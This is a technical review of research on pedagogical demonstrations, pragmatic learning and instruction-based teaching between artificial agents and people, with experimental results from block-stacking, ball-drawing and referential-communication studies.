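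Strouse and colleagues then trained a second agent, Bob, to find the goal by watching Alice. Bob took about 30% longer when she had learned to hide the goal than when she had learned to share it. But they had to train Bob on Alice's behaviour, and they reported only the best of ten trained versions of Bob for each version of Alice. As they point out, an observer with limited abilities may not decode everything her actions reveal. The own-goal reward is stricter in one respect, because it requires that at least one observer, the agent itself, can decode the behaviour.

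In a related method, the agent explicitly assumes that its observer is a copy of itself. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, add α log P(π | a, s) to the value of each action, where P is the probability that this observer assigns to the agent's true policy π. They tested it on an agent that had to cross a tunnel while walking on one colour as much as possible. As α rose from 0 to 5, the agent's legibility score rose from 0.30 to 0.51, but its chance of crossing without hitting an obstacle fell from 99% to 87%. The agent can give up some success for clarity because the bonus applies to every action, whether or not it completes the tunnel. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) describes a similar reward based on goals.

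### Pragmatism without a model of the teacher

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge that neither agent in their experiments models the other. The teacher does not predict what its particular learner will infer, and the learner does not consider why the teacher chose one demonstration over another. By contrast, the teacher in *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* models the learner's goal and senses.

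*Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022), an earlier version of the project, included a simple form of that reasoning. In its variant of the squeaking-ball experiment with infants, the teacher drew two balls from a box that held mostly purple ones. If the teacher's draws were improbable five times in a row, the learner concluded that the teacher was avoiding purple balls on purpose, and therefore that purple balls achieved nothing. The pedagogical teacher already received a reward for predicting its own goal. The later work also gave this reward to the learner, replacing the learner's test for deliberate choices.

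In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) built agents that infer another player's goal by finding the goal that would have led their own policy to produce the same actions. Literal and pragmatic learners both infer goals this way, but the pragmatic learner's extra training changes the policy it uses for the comparison.

That change can have the same effect as reasoning about the teacher. The learner uses its own choices as likelihoods, whereas the pragmatic listener in the rational speech act model uses an informative speaker's. If the extra reward has made the learner's choices resemble a pedagogical teacher's, the two calculations give the same answer. In the blocks example, a learner that chooses demonstration 1 a quarter of the time when its goal is A gives B a probability of 4/5 after seeing that demonstration, as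 the pragmatic learner did after one round of reasoning about the teacher.

If the teacher changes, a learner that models the teacher can replace "pedagogical" with "naive" in its model and recalculate. The robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, assumes that a person is choosing actions to inform it, so it becomes certain of a goal when the person's action would be the best choice under that goal and a worse choice under every other. The designer can change this explicit assumption. The learner of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues has no equivalent setting and would have to retrain its policy.

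### When the two agents will agree

Own-goal training is most likely to help when there is only one sensible way to remove the ambiguity, as in the blocks example. Two agents that have never interacted should both find it, provided they have the same goals, actions and rewards. A shared architecture makes them more likely to move in similar ways too. The learner also benefits from training on the teacher's demonstrations, which bring its policy closer to the teacher's.

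The training could also help a learner whose teacher is naive. Rewarding a beginner for recognisable behaviour makes its policies for different goals more distinct. Bayesian goal inference depends on these differences, and some of them will reflect what the goals require of any agent, including the teacher.

A teacher and learner can misunderstand each other when there are several equally good ways to tell goals apart. In the three-goal example from Wang and colleagues, own-goal training would reward an agent for using either of the two ways to match signals with goals. If the teacher used the first and the learner the second, the learner would misinterpret every signal, whereas a learner that guessed between the two goals that fit each signal would be right half the time. The feedback in phase 2 could not correct this, because the learner discards every demonstration that it misinterprets.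 The risk is smaller for a learner that starts untrained, because some of its early guesses will be right by luck and the stored demonstrations will move it towards the teacher's choice.

Agents that train together often settle on arbitrary codes of this kind. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, note that agents trained by playing with copies of themselves develop specialised conventions that fail with new partners. In the cooking game of *OvercookedV2* (2025), agents learned to communicate by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With an unfamiliar partner, some stopped working or kept delivering the wrong dish.

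Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, studied simulated agents that signalled by moving their joints. Pairs that trained together communicated almost perfectly, but agents could not immediately understand partners from other pairs. The researchers then penalized energy use and made some messages more common than others, which gave every pair the same reason to use the least tiring movements for the most common messages. Sharing a body and incentives made agreement possible, but the agents did not reliably reach it. A new observer that saw how much energy each movement used identified only about 34% of messages from a set of ten, no better than always guessing the most common one. The figure rose to about 61% when the researchers first trained the signallers to match energy to messages and changed what the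 signallers' partners could see.

A difference between the agents' bodies can mislead the learner even when there is only one sensible code. If the teacher's arm cannot reach the green block, the teacher must give demonstration 1 for both goals, so the learner should still assign each goal a probability of 1/2. But a learner that can reach the green block, and has trained itself to do so whenever its goal is A, would be almost certain that the goal is B.

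## What the demonstration experiments found

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues tested own-goal training in two simulated environments, one where agents draw balls and one where they arrange three blocks. Pairing a pedagogical teacher with a pragmatic learner worked best in both, but the size of the gain depended heavily on how many demonstrations the learner received.

### The two environments

The ball task adapts the experiment in which infants watched squeaking balls come out of a box. An agent draws two balls, one after the other, from a bucket of mostly purple balls with some orange and pink ones. Each time the agent achieves a goal, a characteristic sound plays.

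| First ball, then second ball | Goals achieved |
|---|---|
| Pink, orange | 1 |
| Orange, orange | 1 |
| Orange, pink | 1 and 2 |
| Any other pair | None (treated as "goal 0") |

Goals 1 and 2 are related in the same way as goals A and B in the blocks example. The agent can achieve goal 1 with or without achieving goal 2, but the only way to achieve goal 2 also achieves goal 1. Each agent here stores the probability of drawing each colour first, and of drawing each colour second given the first, so it needs no neural network. It raises the probability of any sequence that achieves its goal.

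In the block task, nine yes-or-no facts describe an arrangement. Three cover which pairs of blocks are close together, and six cover which block is above which. Only 35 of the 512 combinations of these facts are physically possible, and these are the 35 goals. The reward counts only the relations that the goal requires, so a robot whose goal is to put blue beside green loses no reward if red ends up there too.

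### What the researchers measured

*Goal inference accuracy* is the share of the teacher's demonstrations whose goal the learner identifies correctly. In the block task, the test used 50 demonstrations of each goal, or 1,750 in all, and random guessing would score about 3%. *Own-goal inference accuracy* is the same measure for the agent's own demonstrations. *Goal reaching accuracy* is the learner's average success rate over all the goals, with 50 attempts at each.

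The researchers also multiply goal inference accuracy by goal reaching accuracy, and treat the product as the learner's ability to identify a demonstrated goal and then reach it. This is exact only if the two abilities are independent. If a learner scores 50% on both, the product is 25%, but the true figure could be from 0% to 50%, depending on how many of the goals it recognises it can also reach.

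### Drawing two balls

The naive teacher identified its own goal from 82% of its draws, and the pedagogical teacher did so from all of its own draws. When the goal was 1, the naive teacher alternated between drawing pink then orange and drawing orange then pink, which is ambiguous. The pedagogical teacher always drew pink then orange.

The naive teacher's score is close to the 83% that Bayes' rule predicts if the teacher pursues the three goals equally often and uses each of its two sequences for goal 1 half the time. Orange-pink is then more probable under goal 2 than under goal 1, so an observer who picks the most probable goal is always right about goals 0 and 2 and right half the time about goal 1, for an overall accuracy of 5/6.

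The pedagogical teacher also avoided drawing two orange balls, even though that pair achieves only goal 1. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues explain that an orange first ball leaves the goal unclear until the second draw. But the extra reward depends on the whole sequence, so making the goal clear earlier should not increase it. Another possible explanation is that a teacher that starts with orange sometimes draws pink next and misses the extra reward, so it does better by starting with pink.

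The pedagogical teacher and pragmatic learner reached 100% accuracy in reaching goals about twice as fast as the naive teacher and literal learner. Their combined score was 1, compared with 0.82 for the naive and literal pair. Learners with a naive teacher could not tell goal 1 from goal 2 when they saw orange-pink, and the researchers report that pragmatism helped only when the teacher was pedagogical. This is expected from the earlier block calculations, in which pragmatism made the learner more confident without changing its best guess.

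### Clearer demonstrations with blocks

In the block task, the naive teacher identified its own goal 83.4% of the time and the pedagogical teacher 95.6%. When red and green were swapped in the blocks example, the naive teacher moved blue to red for both goals. The pedagogical teacher moved red to blue when the goal was "blue beside red", and blue to the pair when it was "all three together".

To measure ambiguity more widely, the researchers wrote a list of starting arrangements, each with two goals that a single demonstration could satisfy, and varied the colours. They sampled 500 cases and had each teacher demonstrate each goal separately. A case counted as ambiguous if a teacher's two demonstrations achieved the same goals. With the naive teacher, 64% of cases were ambiguous, compared with 9% with the pedagogical teacher.

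The naive teacher's 64% figure applies only to situations chosen for their ambiguity, not to its demonstrations in general. The result still shows that the pedagogical teacher's demonstrations differ in ways an outsider could see, because the ambiguity score depends on where the blocks end up. The own-goal reward alone would not show this, since an agent might have earned it through tiny differences in speed.

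### What the learners gained

The researchers then trained all four pairings with 100, 500 and 1,000 demonstrations per goal.

| Demonstrations per goal | Teacher and learner | Goal inference accuracy | Goal reaching accuracy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Naive, literal | 30.9% | 50.2% | 0.15 |
| 100 | Naive, pragmatic | 61.3% | 84.8% | 0.52 |
| 100 | Pedagogical, literal | 49.6% | 62.7% | 0.31 |
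| 100 | Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69.2% | 89.4% | 0.62 |
| 500 | Naive, literal | 68.9% | 90.6% | 0.62 |
| 500 | Naive, pragmatic | 76.3% | 95.5% | 0.73 |
| 500 | Pedagogical, literal | 78.8% | 91.5% | 0.72 |
| 500 | Pedagogical, pragmatic | 82.2% | 96.8% | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | Naive, literal | 75.3% | 93.3% | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | Naive, pragmatic | 76.0% | 96.6% | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | Pedagogical, literal | 80.0% | 94.5% | 0.76 |
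| 1,000 | Pedagogical, pragmatic | 84.7% | 97.1% | 0.82 |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, the best pair's combined score was about four times that of the naive and literal pair, and it matched the latter's score with 500. With 1,000, every pair reached at least 93% of goals.

Averaging over the two possible partners separates the two strategies. The next table gives the percentage points that each one added.

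| Demonstrations per goal | Inference: pragmatism | Inference: pedagogy | Reaching: pragmatism | Reaching: pedagogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 13 | 31 | 9 |
| 500 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Pragmatism always improved goal reaching more than pedagogy did. It also improved goal inference more when demonstrations were scarce, but pedagogy helped inference more once the learner had 500 demonstrations per goal.

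### Why pragmatism matters most when demonstrations are scarce

The teachers' accuracy at inferring their own goals from their actions helps to explain this pattern. On average, nobody can infer goals from a teacher's actions more accurately than an observer who knows exactly how likely the teacher is to take each action for each goal. A teacher can calculate these probabilities for itself, though it may not do so correctly, so its own accuracy is a rough ceiling for its learner's. This ceiling was about 83% with the naive teacher and 96% with the pedagogical one. In the ball task, the naive and literal pair's combined score of 0.82 matched the naive teacher's own 82%.

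With 100 naive demonstrations per goal, the literal learner identified 31% of goals, far below the ceiling of 83%. Most of its mistakes therefore came from its own policy, which was still a poor guide to how the teacher would act. Pragmatic training improved that policy and closed more than half of the gap. A pedagogical teacher raises the ceiling, which helps less when the learner is far below it.

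With 1,000 demonstrations, the learner's policy resembles the teacher's more closely, and the ambiguity of the demonstrations becomes a larger part of the problem. Pragmatic learners with a naive teacher had stopped improving, scoring 76.3% at 500 demonstrations and 76.0% at 1,000, and only a clearer teacher raised their score further. Goal reaching had little room to improve at 1,000 demonstrations, because even literal learners with a naive teacher succeeded 93.3% of the time.

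Early mistakes also lead to more mistakes, because the learner discards any demonstration it misinterprets. With fewer demonstrations to learn from, it improves its policy more slowly and so goes on misinterpreting new ones. The teacher gives 3,500 demonstrations, 100 for each of 35 goals. If the final accuracies had applied throughout training, the naive and literal pair would have kept about 1,100 of them and the best pair about 2,400.

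Some of pragmatism's effect on goal reaching, however, may come from a stronger incentive rather than better inference. The pragmatic learner earns its extra reward only when it reaches a goal, so success is worth more to it than to the literal learner. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues found that pragmatic learners were better at inferring their own goals, by a relative margin of 12.4% on average, and say that the size of the extra reward did not affect performance. They do not report a more direct check, which would give a literal learner the same bonus for every success, whether or not it could infer its goal.

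### When demonstrations help and when they do not

A learner trained without demonstrations reached 90% goal-reaching accuracy, but took roughly twice as long as pragmatic learners with a pedagogical teacher. The literal learner with 100 naive demonstrations per goal finished at 50.2%, so it would apparently have done better with no teacher.

When Caselles-Dupré and colleagues cut the number of demonstrations to 10 per goal, no pairing mastered all the goals, although the pedagogical and pragmatic pair still did best. One likely reason, and the one they give, is that demonstrations make up half the data in each of the learner's updates, however few there are. At 10 per goal, 350 demonstrations fill the same half of the data as 35,000 do at 1,000 per goal, so the learner repeats each one about a hundred times as often. Lowering the share would test this explanation.

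The method therefore needs fewer demonstrations than its alternatives, but still far more than a person would want to give. Even the "few demonstrations" setting uses 3,500, and each agent also practises for about 24 million time steps.

### Alternatives to Bayesian inference and to SQIL

A learner could also use a separate neural network to infer the goal from a demonstration. The researchers trained one on the teachers' demonstrations, labelled with the correct goals, and compared it with the pragmatic learner's Bayesian goal inference. The literal learner's scores are added below for comparison.

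| Teacher | Demonstrations per goal | Separate network | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 100 | 38.4% | 30.9% | 61.3% |
| Naive | 500 | 67.1% | 68.9% | 76.3% |
| Naive | 1,000 | 68.2% | 75.3% | 76.0% |
| Pedagogical | 100 | 46.2% | 49.6% | 69.2% |
| Pedagogical | 500 | 70.0% | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| Pedagogical | 1,000 | 82.0% | 80.0% | 84.7% |

The pragmatic learner did better than the network in all six cases, while the literal learner did so in only four. The pragmatic learner's lead was widest with 100 demonstrations per goal, but in that case the literal learner, which used Bayesian inference without pragmatic training, was not clearly better than the network.

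The network also did better with the pedagogical teacher at every setting, by nearly 14 points at 1,000 demonstrations. It has no policy of its own to compare with the teacher's, so the pedagogical demonstrations must contain information that a different kind of observer can use. This is encouraging for using such teachers with other learners. However, the network receives the exact numbers behind each movement, so it might pick up differences that a person would miss.

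The other comparison involved SQIL, which gives demonstrated actions a high reward. The researchers tried three alternatives to their modified version, each with a pedagogical teacher, a pragmatic learner and, judging by the matching scores, 100 demonstrations per goal.

| How the learner used demonstrations | Goal inference accuracy | Goal reaching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only, none of its own experience | 5.3% | 6.2% |
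| Modified SQIL plus behaviour cloning | 2.3% | 52.5% |
| Original SQIL | 59.1% | 73.8% |
| Modified SQIL | 69.2% | 89.4% |

Adding behaviour cloning reduced goal inference to the level of random guessing, even though the learner still reached about half its goals. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues attribute this to cloning, which changes the action probabilities that the inference depends on. A policy that can reach goals may therefore still be useless for inferring someone else's. The original SQIL scored lower, which supports the researchers' decision to also reward the learner's own successes.

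### How strong the evidence is

The best pair scored highest at every number of demonstrations, in two environments with different kinds of policy. The smaller differences are less certain than this main result, partly because Caselles-Dupré and colleagues report 5 random seeds (training runs that differ only in their random numbers) in their description of the metrics but 10 in their appendix.

The number of runs affects whether the results show a statistically significant benefit from a pedagogical teacher when the learner is already pragmatic. With 100 demonstrations per goal, pedagogy raised the pragmatic learner's goal reaching accuracy from 84.8% to 89.4%, with standard deviations of 4.1 and 2.0 points. Applying the researchers' significance test to these numbers gives a p-value of about 0.07 for 5 runs, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and below 0.01 for 10 runs. The researchers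 marked significance only for comparisons with the naive and literal pair, where the differences are much larger.

The set-up was also unusually favourable to communication. The teacher and learner had the same simulated body, actions, kind of neural network and list of 35 goals. The teacher had already mastered the task, and it truthfully told the learner whether each guess was right. Without that feedback, a learner with an accuracy of 31% would have assigned the wrong goal to more than two thirds of its demonstrations. No people or physical robots took part as teachers or learners.

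### Follow-ups and related work

A year later, the same group returned to the block task in *Enhancing Agent Communication and Learning through Action and Language* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2023). They measured the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent learns sooner or reaches a higher level. With demonstrations alone, the area was 28.8 for the naive and literal pair and 35.7 for the pedagogical and pragmatic pair. The learner in this version kept guessing until it found the right goal, so it no longer lost the demonstration after a wrong guess. The pedagogical and pragmatic pair still did better, but the group did not test the two strategies separately.

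The group released its code in 2022, but no other group appears to have published a rerun of the experiments as of 2026. Others have tested the teacher's half of the idea by different methods. In *Guess what I'm doing* (2022), a team in Lisbon found that an inverse reinforcement learning agent learned better from legible demonstrations than from optimal ones.

The same team's *Teammates, Am I Clear?* tested pairs of agents in which only the leader knew which target came next. In a game of collecting food, the follower worked out the target sooner when the leader moved legibly, by at most about one step per item on small grids and by 8 to 17 steps on the largest ones. When the targets were prey that ran away, pairs with a legible leader caught them all in about 90 steps on a 10-by-10 grid, compared with 113 for the other pairs, but the two kinds of pair took equally long on larger grids. The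 researchers suggest that a leader who takes time to be clear gives the prey time to regroup.

In *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) reward an agent for each action that brings an observer's belief closer to the agent's true goal. In their opening example, a leader and a follower must meet at one of several exits. The leader takes a longer route that reveals the exit early, so the follower can take a shortcut, and their combined moves fall from 18 to 16. Liu and colleagues report that the reward also shortened training compared with several standard algorithms.

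Work on language models gives another reason to judge teachers by what their students learn. According to *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), a model's skill at a task does not reliably predict how much other models learn from records of its work. Students learned more from records in which the teacher visibly inspected its environment and checked its results.

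The pragmatic half has less independent support. So far, only one group's experiments support the claim that a learner can become better at understanding a teacher by practising on its own behaviour. The followers in the Lisbon experiments had no own-goal training and interpreted their leaders by ordinary Bayesian inference. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* studies a pragmatic robot in a block-building game, but that robot reasons explicitly about a human who is trying to inform it.

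## Teaching with instructions and combining them with demonstrations

An instruction that states the goal can be ambiguous, just as a demonstration can, because a short description can fit several objects. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) distinguishes this *referential ambiguity* from uncertainty about the action, as when "Deal with the cup" could mean setting it upright or throwing it away.

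Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in language-guided goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, studied referential ambiguity in a version of their block task with a plain red block, a plain blue block and a striped blue block. The goal is to bring together either the two plain blocks, the two blue blocks, or the red and striped blocks. An instruction such as "put the striped block next to the red block" may name only one feature of each block.

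### Fourteen instructions for three goals

The agents have four words: red, blue, plain and striped. These make 16 ordered pairs, but "red next to red" and "striped next to striped" describe nothing, because there is only one red block and one striped block. That leaves 14 instructions.

| Words for the two blocks | Number of instructions | Goals they fit |
|---|---|---|
| Red, striped | 2 | Red and striped |
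| Plain, plain | 1 | Two plain |
| Red, plain | 2 | Two plain |
| Blue, blue | 1 | Two blue |
| Blue, striped | 2 | Two blue |
| Plain, striped | 2 | Red and striped, two blue |
| Red, blue | 2 | Red and striped, two plain |
| Plain, blue | 2 | All three |

The naive teacher picks at random from all the instructions that fit its goal. Eight instructions fit the red and striped blocks, and seven fit each of the other goals. About 63% of the instructions it gives are ambiguous, meaning that they fit more than one goal. The pedagogical teacher uses only the eight instructions that fit a single goal. It picks equally often between two for the red and striped blocks and among three for each of the other goals.

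This rule is stricter than Shafto and colleagues' rule, which makes ambiguous signals less likely but doesn't ban them. The stricter rule also requires every goal to have at least one unambiguous instruction. If the agents had words only for colours, "red next to blue" would be the only way to describe both the goal with the two plain blocks and the goal with the red and striped blocks, so the teacher could not give an instruction for either.

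### Checking by rephrasing

Each agent has an *instruction policy*, which gives the probability of each instruction for each goal. The learner begins with equal probabilities for all the instructions that fit a goal. The teacher and learner then repeat five steps:

1. The teacher picks a goal and gives an instruction for it.
2. The learner infers the goal by Bayesian goal inference, using its own instruction policy for the likelihoods.
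3. The learner picks an instruction for the goal it inferred, and sends this back.
4. The teacher infers a goal from the learner's instruction and tells the learner whether it matches the intended one.
5. If it matches, the learner practises the goal and learns from the attempt. If not, the teacher starts again with a new instruction.

If the teacher says "red next to blue", the learner gives the two plain blocks a probability of 8/15, or 0.53, and the red and striped blocks 0.47. It slightly favours the two plain blocks because that goal has fewer instructions. With a naive teacher, a literal learner that always picks the most probable goal is right about 65% of the time.

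The check can fail even when the learner has understood. Each of a pedagogical teacher's instructions fits only one goal, so the learner always infers the right goal. But a literal learner then rephrases the goal at random, and about 63% of its rephrasings are ambiguous. The pedagogical teacher never uses ambiguous instructions, so it assigns them zero probability under every goal and cannot use Bayes' rule to infer which goal the learner meant. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues do not explain how the teacher handles this. Whether it guesses or rejects the rephrasing, some correct interpretations will fail the check.

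The teacher may also fail to notice a wrong interpretation. If a naive teacher means the red and striped blocks and says "blue next to red", the learner may guess the two plain blocks and reply "red next to blue". That reply fits both goals, so the teacher may approve it.

### Learning a partner's habits

The pragmatic learner changes its instruction policy whenever a check fails. It subtracts 0.1 from the probability of the phrasing it just used for the goal it inferred, then rescales the probabilities for that goal so that they add up to 1. The learner thus learns from feedback how its partner uses words. This is a third sense of pragmatism, distinct from reasoning about why the teacher chose an instruction, as in the rational speech act model, and from earning a reward for inferring its own goal.

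For example, suppose a teacher says "red next to blue" only for the two plain blocks. To request the red and striped blocks, it says "red next to striped". The learner understands but rephrases this as "red next to blue", and the teacher rejects it. The learner then lowers the probability of "red next to blue" for the red and striped blocks from 0.125 to 0.025, which becomes 0.028 after rescaling.

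This also changes how the learner interprets the teacher, because the learner uses the same policy to speak and to infer. The next time it hears "red next to blue", it gives the two plain blocks a probability of 0.84 instead of 0.53.

However, the update can penalise a good phrasing. If the learner takes an ambiguous instruction to mean the two plain blocks and replies "plain next to plain", the check fails because the learner guessed the wrong goal. The learner then becomes less likely to use that phrase, even though it unambiguously names the goal the learner guessed.

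### Results for the four pairings

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues plotted how accurately each learner reached goals against the number of instructions from the teacher. The pair with a naive teacher and a literal learner learned most slowly. Pedagogy and pragmatism each helped alone, and the pair that used both did best.

Communication errors accumulated at a steady rate with literal learners, whose instruction policies never changed. With pragmatic learners, they accumulated quickly at first and then more slowly, and for the pedagogical and pragmatic pair they eventually stopped. That stop is expected from the instruction counts, because only the learner's rephrasing can cause errors with a pedagogical teacher, and a few dozen failed checks would be enough to remove every ambiguous phrasing. With a naive teacher, some errors are unavoidable however well the learner rephrases.

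The researchers also tried teachers that preferred to describe blocks by colour or by texture. Pragmatic learners could use these preferences to do nearly as well as with a pedagogical teacher, but literal learners could not take advantage of them. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues describe these teachers as unambiguous to anyone who knows their preferences, but a teacher that used only colour words would still describe two of the goals identically, so the teachers must sometimes have used the other feature.

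These results show that better communication reduces the number of instructions a learner needs, but not necessarily the amount of practice. An instruction in this experiment contains no information about how to move a block, and the learner practises only after passing the check. Pairs that communicate well therefore get more practice from the same number of instructions. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues presented this work as a workshop poster, used only three goals and showed the comparisons as curves, so the size of the benefit is less certain than in their demonstration experiments.

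### Do language models learn a partner's wording?

People readily adapt to each other's descriptions. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked one partner in each pair to describe 12 baskets, in order, so that the other could pick them out from a set of 16. Over four rounds with the same baskets, the accuracy of human pairs rose from 80% to over 90%, while their descriptions became shorter. One pair settled on "scary rodent" as its description of one basket.

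The accuracy of pairs of GPT-5.2 models fell from 92% to 77%. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy began at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points per round. The model sometimes described baskets in the wrong order, and it kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked.

*Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested whether different prompts would help. It also let the models see pictures from earlier rounds, and accuracy was high under both kinds of prompt. Pairs of GPT-5.5 models told to be informative but concise still used about 710 words per round. Explicit instructions to shorten their descriptions over the rounds cut this by 76%, and the models still matched 97.5% of the baskets in the last round. They could evidently use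 short, stable names, but did not do so without those instructions. The prompts also differed in other ways, such as the required output format, so the instruction to be brief may not explain the whole difference.

Models may also fail to check what they have understood. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), GPT-5-mini asked for clarification more often when it was uncertain, but the Qwen2.5-VL models' requests were only weakly related to their uncertainty. Answers from humans rarely improved the models' performance, partly because many of the models' questions were uninformative.

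More detailed feedback could help a model that gives instructions, because "right" or "wrong" does not show which part of a description confused the listener. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026), models that learned to describe objects from estimates of where a listener would look while searching produced better descriptions than models that learned only from whether the listener found the object.

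### Showing and telling artificial learners

In their 2023 follow-up, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues compared demonstrations with instructions in the block-stacking task. When the learner inferred the right goal from a demonstration, it added the demonstration to its stored experience. If it inferred the goal from an instruction, it instead received a series of subgoals to practise. Instructions therefore gave the learner more than the goal, but still did not show it any movements.

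The table gives the area under each learning curve (larger is better).

| Teaching signals | Naive and literal | Pedagogical and pragmatic | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 28.8 | 35.7 | 6.9 |
| Instructions only | 28.3 | 30.6 | 2.3 |
| Demonstrations, then instructions | 34.3 | 36.2 | 1.9 |
| Instructions, then demonstrations | 31.2 | 34.2 | 3.0 |

Pedagogy and pragmatism helped in every case. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues put the average gain at 2 points, but the gains in their table average about 3.5. The gains in the three conditions that included instructions average 2.4, which is closer to the reported 2 points.

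They also conclude that using both kinds of signal is better than using either alone, whatever the order. This is true for the naive and literal pairs, but the pedagogical and pragmatic pairs scored higher with demonstrations alone (35.7) than with instructions followed by demonstrations (34.2). For these pairs, the better order added only 0.5 points to demonstrations alone, and the table gives no margins of error.

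Instructions seem to provide much of the same benefit as pedagogy and pragmatism. Compared with a naive teacher giving only demonstrations to a literal learner, adding instructions after the demonstrations gained 5.5 points, while making the teacher pedagogical and the learner pragmatic gained 6.9. Doing both gained 7.4 points, far less than the sum of the two gains, 12.4.

The evidence for starting with demonstrations is more consistent. Demonstrating first was better by 3.1 points for the naive and literal pairs and by 2.0 points for the others. This is probably because an untrained learner gains little from knowing its next subgoal if it cannot yet move a block reliably. A demonstration gives it successful movements to learn from, and instructions can direct its practice later.

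### Showing and telling people

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues relate this result to *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), an experiment on human teaching. Learners had eight seconds per round to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. Over ten rounds, they had to work out how the values depended on shape and colour. After each round, the teacher either sent messages or played the level again while the learner watched. All the teachers could see the objects' values, but only some could see the shapes and colours that the learner saw.

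The study included 164 pairs, as well as 111 people who played alone. The highest possible score was 186.

| How people learned | Average score |
|---|---|
| Messages, teacher saw shapes and colours | 100 |
| Messages, teacher saw only values | 59 |
| Demonstrations, teacher saw shapes and colours | 98 |
| Demonstrations, teacher saw only values | 105 |
| No teacher | 59 |
| No teacher, but the player saw the values | 168 |

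Messages were as useful as demonstrations when both people could see the same features, but no better than having no teacher when they could not. Teachers who could see the features wrote messages like "pink is high positive", which learners could apply in the next round. Teachers who could not see them had to refer to particular objects, such as the first one the learner had collected, and these comments did not help much with new objects. The artificial agents in the instruction experiment did not have this problem, because they shared all four words for the blocks.

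Learners who watched demonstrations were more likely to learn the broad rule that circles were valuable. Those who received messages from teachers with a full view were better at learning which coloured circle was worth most, but many of these teachers were late to mention that triangles were worthless, or never did.

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) then varied the difficulty of the lesson. Objects were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, and each was worth either 1 or −1. In the simplest version, one feature determined the value. A harder rule might make solid pink shapes and hollow blue shapes valuable. After ten rounds, the learner in each of 208 pairs gave a value for each of the eight possible objects.

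Language had a greater advantage over demonstrations when the rules were more complicated. In the researchers' regression, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstrations for the simplest rules, 2.3 times for the intermediate ones and 3.6 times for the hardest. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the real one. For instance, if the teacher collected mostly triangles, a learner might conclude that all triangles were good.

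A second experiment with 284 pairs hid the features from some of the teachers. As in 2020, this made messages much less effective but had little effect on demonstrations. One of these teachers listed the value of every object in every round, but most found such thorough descriptions impractical.

Most people who taught by demonstration behaved like naive teachers. In the second experiment, 75% of their demonstrations earned the highest possible score. Teachers in 2020 also mostly played to win, even though their own scores did not count and they could have collected a single object to show its value. In the coloured-tile game of Ho and colleagues, by contrast, people took long detours to show which colours were safe. The eight-second limit may have left the teachers who played to win too little time for detours, or they may have thought playing well was informative enough.

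With the intermediate rules, people who taught by demonstration rated the game easy, while their learners rated it hard. With language, teachers and learners agreed on the difficulty, which depended on whether the teacher could see the features. These ratings suggest that a demonstration can be easy to give because it leaves the learner to work out the rule.

Each pair in these experiments used only one method, so the experiments do not establish which should come first. Sumers and colleagues suggested in 2020 that teachers could start with demonstrations and then use words to correct particular mistakes. The 2023 results with artificial agents support that suggestion, but the human studies did not test it.

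### Why language helps with harder lessons

People already share a language when they play these games, which could explain language's advantage. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, therefore trained pairs of neural networks that had to develop their own language. The teacher received the point value of each colour and shape, then sent the student either a message of ten arbitrary symbols or two examples of good choices. The student then chose among three new objects.

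With three colours and three shapes, demonstrations worked better for sets of values that the agents had not seen in training. Language worked better as the number of colours and shapes increased. Three colours and three shapes allow 84 possible sets of three objects to use as an example, while six of each allow 7,140. The number of useful generalisations, such as "red is good", grows much more slowly.

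Language also worked better than demonstrations when the teacher had less training. When teachers had trained on only 5% of the possible sets of values, students who received demonstrations chose at random, while students who received messages still did well above chance. In one such run, the teacher used only two different messages. Yu and colleagues infer that these messages described broad patterns in the values, since two messages could not identify each set separately.

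As with human teachers, the choice of examples mattered. Students did better when the teacher had learned to select its demonstrations than when it picked them at random.

### Using both signals for the same goal

The agents in the 2023 block task received demonstrations in one period and instructions in another. A teacher could instead give both for the same goal. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, used Bayes' rule to combine written advice with a player's own experience of a video game:

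P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

Here T is a possible set of game rules, E is the player's experience and L is the advice. A language model estimated the probability that someone who believed T would write L. In tests on ten games, advice helped both people and the artificial player learn faster and avoid risky moves.

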